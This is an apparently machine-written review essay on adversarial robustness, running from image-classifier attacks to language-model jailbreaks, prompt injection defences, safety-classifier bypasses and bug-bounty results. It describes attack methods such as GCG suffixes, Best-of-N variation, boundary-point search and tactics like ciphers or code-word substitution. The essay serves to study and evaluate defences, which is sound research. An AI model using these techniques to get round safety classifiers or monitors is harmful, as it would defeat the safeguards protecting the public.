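The gap is wider for the larger ImageNet photographs, which fits the factor of about √D that *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves for linear classifiers. For CIFAR-10 that factor is 55, so noise at ten times the size should also have flipped almost none of those pictures. It flipped 40.6% of them, so either the boundaries curve or the gradient attack missed some errors closer to the original pictures.

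### Training on the attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried to defend a network by training it on a mixture of ordinary digits and FGSM-altered ones, generating new alterations as the weights changed. Its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained two networks on digits with random noise, using the same limit ε, and these still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of attacked digits. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, so training on noise almost never exposes the network to changes as damaging as those FGSM makes.

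The 17.9% was for a one-step attack, however. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM pictures with a large ε adapt to that narrow set of alterations and show no resistance to PGD. They therefore stated the goal as a game between attacker and developer:

min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches within the limit for the alteration δ that gives the highest loss. The outer minimum is training, which searches for the weights θ that keep this highest loss low on average. The developer runs seven rounds of PGD on every training picture and then updates the weights using the altered pictures, which multiplies the computation needed for training.

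Adversarial training also requires larger networks. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task predicted the same class for every image when trained against strong attacks. The large CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered images was 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

### Defences that only stopped the attacker's program

Many other defences looked better than adversarial training until somebody attacked them properly. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference, all said to withstand attackers with white-box access. Seven worked by making the gradient useless. Some passed the picture through a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. Others altered the picture at random, so the gradient changed each time, or processed it through so many stages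 that the gradient vanished or exploded.

The errors were still there, and Athalye and colleagues found ways to follow the gradient again. For a filter that leaves a picture nearly unchanged, they ran the real filter forwards but computed the gradient as if the filter did nothing. The resulting direction is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. For random alterations, they averaged the gradient over many samples. Their attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences, and to 55% for the seventh, on handwritten digits. Adversarial training using the method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy.

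The researchers also published warning signs that other evaluators can check for. Something is wrong if a one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack, if an attack without the gradient succeeds more often than one with it, or if an attack with no limit on how much it can change the image ever fails.

Six years later, defences still failed in this way. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) examined Sabre, a filter published at one of the top computer security conferences. Its developers claimed to have cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. They also reported about 93% accuracy against an attacker who could shift every pixel by half its range, which is impossible because such an attacker can turn any picture uniform grey.

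The cause was a line in the evaluation code that replaced the filter's real gradient with a poor substitute. Carlini removed it, and robust accuracy fell to 0%. The developers revised the defence three times, and each time he broke the new version by changing about one line. A version that reduced digits to pure black and white did keep some protection. In the final version, following the gradient made the classifier more accurate, so Carlini reversed the steps. Accuracy fell to 4%, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

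A model can score high accuracy under attack because it is robust or because the attack is broken. Telling these apart takes an adaptive attack, which requires skill to build. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could build such attacks unaided. One agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but 13% of those from real research code. An agent with a stronger model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the research defences. These models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may well do better.

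### Where robust accuracy stands

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. *VanillaBench* gives its leaders as of July 2026:

| Pictures and limit | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes), 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

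(The chart captions in *VanillaBench* put the top of the CIFAR-10 range at 64%, but its text gives 75.28%. An older copy of the leaderboard that Carlini, in *Initial Query*, reproduces already lists 71.07% for a model from 2023, so the higher figure must be right.)

The record for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen about 30 points from the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017, though the attacks differ. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini says progress has plateaued after some nine thousand papers, on a task that "any five year old in the world" can do.

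Robust networks are also still less accurate on unperturbed images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

Some of the remaining gap may be impossible to close. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10, and the top network in *VanillaBench* has the same architecture. In a 2024 study, Bartoldson and colleagues modelled how robustness grows with the size of the network and its training data, and predicted that it would level off below 100%. They also found that people mislabel some of the attacked pictures because the attack has changed what the pictures show, which suggests that 100% is the wrong target for this test.

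Paul Christiano's guess that enough capacity and data would make networks robust to small changes in their inputs has so far proved only partly right. With adversarial training, classifiers can withstand the best standard attacks on most CIFAR-10 images when the changes to each image stay within one small limit. But those attacks still lower accuracy by 18 points, and the gap will not close soon at the rate leaderboard scores are improving.

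### Errors, or cues that people can't see

Researchers disagree about why these failures exist, which affects what to expect from other systems. Ford and colleagues linked the distance to the nearest error with the error rate under noise, and they regard the failures as ordinary test error. On this view, robustness to attack and to everyday corruption should improve together, and they recommend testing defences on both. Any system with many inputs and a small remaining error rate should then be vulnerable to gradient-based search, and better generalization should help, but slowly.

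Ilyas and colleagues proposed a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), arguing that pictures contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that predict the label. Training only for accuracy rewards a network for using these patterns, and an attacker can change them without visibly changing the picture. To test this, they altered pictures until a network assigned them a chosen wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures alone. The new network did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures, which is hard to explain if the alterations are meaningless noise.

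The fragile-features account also explains why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data would learn the same patterns. Mądry and colleagues found that attacks computed on an ordinary copy of their robust network lowered the robust network's accuracy only from 87.3% to 86.0%, while attacks computed on another robust copy lowered it to 64.2%. One would expect this if the ordinary copy relied on patterns that the robust network had learned to ignore.

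If the fragile-features account is right, more test data of the same kind can't reveal the problem, because those features work on that data too. A reward model could have the same weakness. If confident wording accompanied correct answers in its training data, it might reward the wording, and a search for high scores could then produce confidently worded wrong answers. Ford and colleagues' account gives less reason to expect errors in any particular direction. Both accounts are probably true to some extent, since a network may make plain errors and also rely on fragile cues.

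### Whether tiny changes matter

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues objected in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that few real attackers need such small changes. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, write over it or choose another picture, and nobody compares the result with an original. Carlini concedes the point in his talk, saying "This is not a real threat" after showing a cat that a classifier labels as guacamole.

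The objection is right about security. A robust accuracy of 75% at a limit of 8/255 is little evidence of how a classifier would perform against an attacker who exceeds that limit, and Athalye and colleagues note that training against one type of small change gives only limited protection against others. The objection is weaker against using these attacks as evidence about search, because the small limit keeps the correct label the same in nearly all cases, so researchers can count failures without arguing over the right answer.

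Carlini gives another reason to study attackers, which also applies to accidental failures. He argues that if someone trying to cause a failure can't, chance won't cause it either. This holds only to the extent that the attacker searched well, as the Sabre episode shows.

### What the attacker is given

Attackers of image classifiers have two advantages that most other searchers lack. The first is white-box access, which lets them use the network's weights to compute gradients. Seven steps of PGD using the network's own gradient lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' robust network to 50.0%, while the same attack computed on the independent robust copy lowered it to 64.2%. An attacker without the weights can still do damage if a similar model is available, but the drop in accuracy is over a third smaller.

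The attacker's second advantage is a known label. The attacker knows that the picture shows a cat and will still show a cat after it is altered, so the loss measures exactly what the attacker wants. The loss also changes smoothly with the input, and the attacker can see at once whether the attack has worked. An AI system in training usually has neither advantage, because it receives a score for each output but not the evaluator's gradient or the output's true value.

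Outside attackers also lose part of the second advantage against language models. Carlini points out that no formula equals 1 whenever a model has explained how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise, so attackers use substitutes, such as raising the probability that the answer opens with an agreement to help. They also have to choose among separate tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of following a gradient in small steps. Carlini concedes that text might be easier to defend than images because it has fewer possible inputs, but he worries more about testing. He says he can find out within two days whether a defence for image classifiers works, and he doesn't think anyone knows how to do this for a language model.

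## Laboratory attacks on language models

Ziegler and colleagues, like Carlini, had no formula for the failure they were looking for, an injury in a story, so they paid people to search for it. Their first classifier missed two injurious passages in a set of 100,033 ordinary samples, or about one in 50,000. Because this estimate rests on only two misses, it is imprecise, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 14,000 to one in 400,000.

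Ziegler and colleagues then trained the classifier on attacks in three rounds, using 1,492 passages that contractors wrote by hand, 12,514 GPT-3 paraphrases, and 4,904 rewrites that contractors made with the word-highlighting tool. They tested a classifier after each round, and every version missed two or three of the injurious passages in the ordinary samples. These results showed no benefit from the training, but the time that contractors needed to find a failure roughly doubled, with or without the tool. The increase without the tool is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 3.5 times, and Ziegler and colleagues call it a tripling in their conference abstract.

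At one failure per 50,000 samples, a person spending ten seconds on each sample would need about 140 hours to find a failure by chance. A contractor with the tool needed less than half an hour, even after the training. The looser cut-off for the contractors' attacks explains part of this roughly 300-fold gap, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

The remaining failures also seemed milder. One researcher, who didn't know which classifier each attack had fooled, rated the injuries in attacks on the later classifiers as less severe. But the contractors tended to submit borderline cases, and when the researchers used the same tool, they found more blatant ones. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so the training had probably left old errors in place rather than created new ones.

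### Searching for a suffix

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, handed the search to a program. Their attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a short string of tokens, the suffix, to a forbidden request. It looks for the suffix s that minimizes

L(s) = −log p(y | request + s),

where y is an opening that agrees to the request and restates it, and p is the probability that the model begins its answer that way. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the separate tokens. If y has ten tokens and each has a probability of one half, p is about 0.001 and the loss is 6.9.

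With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes. GCG can't move between tokens in small steps, so it uses the gradient only to pick out promising replacements, then runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the best. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives GCG's budget for a 20-token suffix as 500 steps of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries in total. That covers a tiny fraction of the possible suffixes, so the search relies almost entirely on the gradient for guidance.

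Zou and colleagues used GCG to obtain harmful behaviour from Vicuna, an open model, for 99 of 100 requests. In a harder test, the model had to produce a specified harmful string exactly, and GCG succeeded for 88 of 100 strings. AutoPrompt, an older method that differs mainly in fixing the position of each replacement in advance, succeeded for 25, and two other optimizers succeeded for none. Testing with only those two would have made Vicuna appear secure against this kind of attack.

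The attacker's score is a proxy too. If it rewarded only an agreeable first word, a suffix that changed the subject to something harmless would still score well. Zou and colleagues therefore made the target opening restate the request.

Zou and colleagues also optimized a single suffix against many requests and several open models at once, then tried it on commercial models whose weights they couldn't see. It worked for up to 84% of requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. They suspect that the suffix carried over so well to the GPT models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. This resembles the transfer between image classifiers with similar training data. The low figure for Claude shows that a suffix from one model may not work on another.

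### Random variations of a request

Attacks can succeed without gradients. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made random changes to the spelling and capitalization of a harmful request and kept sending new versions until the model gave a harmful answer. This repeated sampling barely counts as search, because the attacker learns nothing from a failed attempt.

Hughes and colleagues tested 159 requests and checked all apparent successes by hand. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.6% of the requests succeeded when sent once in plain form, 41% succeeded with 100 variations, and 78% with 10,000. On GPT-4o, 100 variations cost $9 and 50% of the requests succeeded. The first column below is calculated from the ratios they report, and all figures are shares of requests.

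| Model | 500 repeats of the plain request | 500 random variations | 10,000 random variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 19% | 68% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | about 2.5% | 56% | 89% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 7% | 24% | 50% |

Some requests to Claude are far harder to break than others, which is also an assumption of the models of repeated sampling. If every request had the same 0.6% chance of success on each attempt, 100 attempts would break 45% of the requests, close to the observed 41%, but 10,000 attempts would break practically all of them, rather than the observed 78%.

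Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve

−log(success rate) = aN^(−b),

where N is the number of variations. From the first 1,000 variations, they could predict the final success rate with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. For Claude, the left side falls from 0.89 at 100 variations to 0.25 at 10,000. If it kept falling at that rate, a million variations would break about 93% of the requests. This is a long extrapolation from a curve whose exact form *Escaping Alignment* disputes.

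The attempts also have to differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that if the prompt never changes and the model always gives the same response, 10,000 attempts amount to one. It recommends dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00.

When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful variation again, it worked only about 20% of the time. Many of their successes were therefore partly luck, although an attacker who wants one answer needs only one success. Adding a long prefix of examples to the request cut the number of variations needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274.

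### Twelve defences

The attacks described so far were general-purpose, and a developer can train a model against them or filter them out. Nasr and colleagues criticise most developers of defences for testing their work with such attacks, either a fixed list of old ones or GCG run unchanged with little compute. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each. Some of these defences are meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI system will read while working for somebody else.

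| Type of defence | Defence | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markings in the prompt | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A secret check | Data Sentinel | attacker's task done with over 80% accuracy |
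| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

Except for Data Sentinel, these figures are the share of test cases in which an attack succeeded. Developers had reported rates near zero for most of the defences. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the standard attacks in a public benchmark succeeded in as few as 1% of cases, while the adaptive attack succeeded in over 95%. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

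This is the strongest laboratory evidence that a low failure rate against known attacks doesn't predict the failure rate against a search. The 1% figure came from a test against attackers, which is stricter than a test on ordinary inputs, but those attackers didn't respond to the defence.

Results against two of the defences suggest how much attackers gain from better search and better information. Best-of-N broke a model with Circuit Breakers on 52% of requests after 10,000 variations, while Nasr and colleagues reached 100% using reinforcement learning, although the two groups may not have tested identical set-ups. Against MELON, which runs the AI system a second time with a different task and compares its actions, an attack developed without knowledge of the design succeeded in 76% of cases. Using knowledge of the design raised this to 95%.

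Nasr and colleagues used four methods to find attacks. One followed gradients. Another used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, with a reward based on the target's behaviour. In the third, a language model proposed changes to earlier attacks and a program kept the best. The fourth was a competition with over 500 human participants. Language models did much of the searching, which shows that they can find such failures when researchers set them the task.

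Gradient attacks were the least dependable of these methods. They broke RPO in 96% of cases, but Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable", because a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways. They recommend methods that work on the text directly. On a selected subset of defences and scenarios, the third method succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison was uneven, since hundreds of people competed against one program. Still, the result is the reverse of what researchers found with images, where simple programs beat any person, and it means that a defence that survives every automated attack may still fail against a determined human.

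Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. When attacking detectors, their program also received the detector's confidence score, which most real attackers wouldn't see. They acknowledge that detectors can still be useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Researchers often use a classifier to judge whether a model's answer is harmful. Nasr and colleagues found that their attack programs, which were meant to break the model, could also exploit flaws in the classifier. An attack could then score as a success without drawing anything harmful from the model, so they checked every success by hand.

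### One bit per query

Commercial systems give attackers much less information. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, attacked two of them using a single bit of information per query, namely whether a safety classifier had flagged it. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, chose classifiers that had already held up well in bug bounties. One was Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screened conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with biological weapons, and the other screened inputs to GPT-5 for the same danger.

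A strong classifier flags every early attempt at a seriously harmful question, so the attacker can't tell which attempts came closer to working. Davies and colleagues got around this by starting with easier targets that the classifier didn't always flag. They also focused their queries on test cases where the classifier flagged some candidate attacks but not others, since only those cases could show which candidates were better.

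They compared their method with unguided sampling on a simpler system, a small language model they instructed to act as a classifier. The guided search succeeded after 25,000 to 30,000 queries. Random strings of the same type never succeeded, and searching with the easier targets but without the selected test cases took about five times as long.

For the commercial systems, the search took 660,000 queries and $330 against Constitutional Classifiers, and 800,000 queries and $210 against GPT-5's classifier. Each search produced a universal jailbreak, which also worked on harmful questions not used in the search. Davies and colleagues graded the answers to such questions against a list of specific technical details. Without the attack, answers from both systems scored 0%.

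| System | Average score | Best of 50 tries per question |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, attack alone | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| Constitutional Classifiers, with follow-up prompts | 68% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5's input classifier | 75.6% | 94.3% |

The averages leave out empty responses, so they overstate what an attacker would get from a typical attempt. They also measure how detailed the responses were, not the share of attempts that worked.

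Davies and colleagues automated only the attack on the classifiers. Claude and GPT-5 are also trained to refuse such questions, and the team got past that training with a jailbreak that people had found. The method took months to develop, and the published version omits details an attacker would need.

The search also set off a very large number of flags. The researchers used accounts that were exempt from bans, and OpenAI would probably have stopped an ordinary account long before the 800,000th query. The researchers conclude that developers should watch for patterns across many queries, since a classifier that judges each conversation separately will have trouble stopping an attack like this. Because the search was easy to notice, it limits the worst-case argument's claim that a safeguard with rare errors gives no protection. A cheap search could find errors in both classifiers, but a developer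 who acts on the early flags can end the search before it succeeds. An attacker who could run the same search on a private copy of the classifier would raise no flags.

### A broken rule and a misclassified image

A small change to a picture doesn't change its correct label, but someone attempting a jailbreak can change the request as much as they like, which can change the right answer. For example, if someone asks how to hide a crime and then asks instead for a general comparison of privacy tools, a helpful reply to the second question may break no rule.

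In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI gave an attacking model a list of harmful requests and up to 25 attempts to get relevant information from the target model. The attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts, often by rewording a request to remove any sign of bad intent. The grader compared each answer with the original harmful request, while the target applied its own policy to the reworded one. Zaremba and colleagues attributed the successes to this mismatch rather than to a lack of robustness. Even human judges often disagreed about whether such answers broke the rules.

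A jailbreak success rate can therefore include cases where the model misapplied a clear rule, cases where the rule was unclear, and cases where the grader was wrong. The rate also depends on what counts as success. Hughes and colleagues counted any answer that gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if the answer was incomplete. Such rates are weaker evidence of plain error than robust accuracy on images is.

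Loopholes in a rule may be more relevant to AI safety than errors in applying it. People write the rules for AI systems in ordinary language, and a capable optimizer could look for options that satisfy the wording but defeat the purpose. Even an evaluator that applied its rule perfectly would approve those options. Zaremba and colleagues compare the rule to a law and the model to a judge, but they tested only how well the model applies the rule.

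### Larger models and longer reasoning

If these failures came from immaturity, they should fade as models improve. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested this mainly with classifiers, using models from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters (adjustable weights). When the models classified film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest in almost 100% of cases and the largest in under 20%. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare word lengths, size made no difference.

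Adversarial training helped much more reliably. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for every size of model. The protection carried over to a weaker attack not used in training, but no model trained on attack strings at the end of the text reliably resisted strings at the start. Howe and colleagues also tried training on random strings, much as Goodfellow and colleagues had tried random noise on digits. This lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75% and helped larger models less.

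Howe and colleagues then compared how much compute attackers and defenders need. At every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore a 2% success rate by less than doubling the compute used for the attack. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, however, and if that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. The models were small even at the time, so the trend is reason for only modest hope.

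Giving models more time to reason has produced clearer gains. Zaremba and colleagues let two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, spend more computation on each answer, without training them against the attacks. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic problems with misleading text in the prompt, the attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero. On ambiguous misuse requests, they found little evidence that more reasoning helped.

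They also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. The average number of attempts per success was 11.0 at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. Attacks found at other levels worked 36% of the time against the lowest level and 19% against the highest. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 20 successful attacks per level. Ziegler and colleagues also about doubled the attacker's effort, using adversarial training, but here the gain came without any special training.

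Longer reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Zaremba and colleagues found that a prompt could induce o1-mini to reason less, which made it easier to fool, though a developer can monitor for unusually short reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open models become more robust when they reason for longer, if the attacker can't see the reasoning. They also found that more reasoning consistently made the models less robust when the attacker could see it.

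*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that the results are uneven because extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input are close to what the model saw in training. In its experiments, reasoning helped most in models that were already robust, and differences in model size didn't explain this. If this is right, a developer could expect adversarial training and longer reasoning to reinforce each other, but longer reasoning alone to do little for a fragile model.

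All the models in these four studies date from 2025 or earlier. Davies and colleagues attacked stronger models in 2026, but their attack doesn't measure how much the models' size or reasoning helped, because the search targeted the separate classifiers and a jailbreak found by humans got past the models themselves.

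## Contests, bug bounties and official tests of deployed models

When Anthropic invites outsiders to attack its safeguards, it publishes how many people tried and how long they spent, so its results include the attempts that failed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first large contest, which tested an early version of the safeguard that Davies and colleagues broke with an automated search in 2026. The safeguard uses two classifiers. One reads the user's message, and the other reads the language model's answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer at any point. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

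Anthropic invited 405 people to try to find a single jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with rewards of up to $15,000. Of those invited, 183 took an active part. They spent about 4,700 hours in total (90% interval 3,200 to 7,400) and submitted 113 reports. An answer counted if it had at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions, but none contained answers to all ten. When answers had to match the full detail of an unguarded model, no report had more than five.

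Sharma and colleagues asked for a universal jailbreak because they expect a non-expert to need help with many consecutive steps. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions by combining several jailbreaks. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting such an answer for each step of a ten-step project, they would get all ten answers only 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues offer a similar calculation only as an illustration, and it overstates the safeguard's protection because an attacker may find a missing step in a textbook or get it from another model.

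The classifiers tested in the contest also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. The best reports mostly exploited the grader. Their writers reworded questions until they looked innocent, or got Claude to write so much that some of the text matched the grader's checklist. One report seemed to answer all ten questions, but its writer had benefited from a bug that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count it because the classifier had worked, but an attacker can use a bug in the surrounding software just as well as an error in the classifier.

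In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude online for a week and challenged the public to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours in total. Four participants got through all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had found a borderline one, because they had to feed the model parts of one answer. The most effective methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the name of a nerve agent with "water".

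Participants found one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours of combined effort, and most of those hours were spent by people who never found one. The average participant spent 11 hours, and the winner needed less than a week. Someone who doesn't know how good they are at jailbreaking might reasonably expect to need about 3,700 hours. A company that wants to know whether anybody will succeed should pay more attention to the winner's time and to how many people are trying.

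Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants could see from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal operation it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weaknesses those people found.

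### The 2026 version

Later attackers found two weaknesses in the design. They could scatter a forbidden question through harmless text, such as computer code, and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model answer in riddles or code words that looked innocent to a classifier that saw only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses these attacks with a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. To save money, the final system first runs a check on the model's internal activity that takes very little computation, and sends only suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of traffic, to the full classifier.

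Bug bounties with eight target questions tested each stage of the work. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
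| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The clearest progress here is that refusals have fallen from 44% in the first contest, so a company can now run a strong classifier without annoying many of its customers.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the table suggests. If the final system had been as easy to break as the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average. The chance of seeing one or none would have been 12%, and the chance of seeing no jailbreak that answered all eight questions would have been about one in three. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they are not. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions, the payments and the guarded model between tests. The single high-risk jailbreak of the final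 system took 30 hours to find, while those that answered all eight questions on the oldest system took 27 hours on average.

The bounty's count of zero universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system also depends on who took part. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty may end without a winner simply because the best attackers didn't enter.

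Some jailbreaks are less useful to attackers because they confuse the model. Cunningham and colleagues applied two scatter-and-disguise attacks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered hard multiple-choice science questions. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers expect attackers to find versions that reduce accuracy less.

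### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models in cooperation with the companies that make them. In early tests of four models, it got past the safeguards in 90% to 100% of cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that its researchers have found universal jailbreaks for every system they have tested. Under these jailbreaks, the models gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would have.

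The researchers also compared two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the older one's safeguards against biological misuse, using a technique that was already public. The newer one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team (people who simulate attacks), credits the improvement to effort and investment rather than smarter models. In a public contest, models' scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack, which supports his view.

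Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the results for both come from the best-defended subject. The summary of Davies's talk gives times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and says models with public weights are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Once the weights are public, anyone can switch off the monitoring and train away the refusals, and the developer can't repair the safeguards.

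The most recent time comes from a New York Times story that The Star carried in May as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The earlier seven hours were for biology, so the new time doesn't show a decline. If anything, it suggests that companies have begun to add safeguards in more than one subject. But the red team also uses a program that sends thousands of prompts automatically, so six hours of an expert's time may now cover far more attempts than it once did.

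*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures a model's robustness by how much it would cost to find a jailbreak. Researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, and a program recombined them into several hundred thousand prompts. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Using the program to find an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every subject tested would cost $58, or $24 for hacking alone. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

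These prices apply only to that program. FAR.AI says that a skilled attacker who learned from each result would do better, and that for some models such expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The ranking is probably more reliable than the dollar figures, because all four models faced the same attacks. The ranking also means that people who can't get an answer from Fable 5 can try Grok instead.

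### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the model without the classifiers that protect the public product. One test used a fixed set of prompts that other language models had written to break earlier GPT models. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If language models also wrote these prompts to break earlier GPT models, the comparison overstates Astra's improvement, because prompts selected for beating older models tend to do worse against any new one.

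A refusal rate of 91.5% per request would also give little protection against repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker with 20 attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time. OpenAI therefore used a stricter measure in another test, in which attack models adapt to Astra's answers. For a budget of n attempts, Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models, even though OpenAI had kept these attackers out of its training.

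The share of prompt injection attacks that Astra resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of 18. Under the same assumption of independence, an attacker would need about 330 attempts for an even chance of success, up from 18. How much protection this provides depends on whether anyone notices the repeated attempts.

### What counts as a jailbreak

These organisations define a universal jailbreak differently. Anthropic's first contest required answers to all ten questions, while FAR.AI requires answers to more than three quarters of the requests in a subject. Cunningham and colleagues, in a footnote, require answers to only a majority of the target questions. The first contest officially ended with no universal jailbreak, but under the majority rule it produced at least nine, with answers at half the full detail. The final 2026 system is also officially unbroken,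 but would have one under the same rule.

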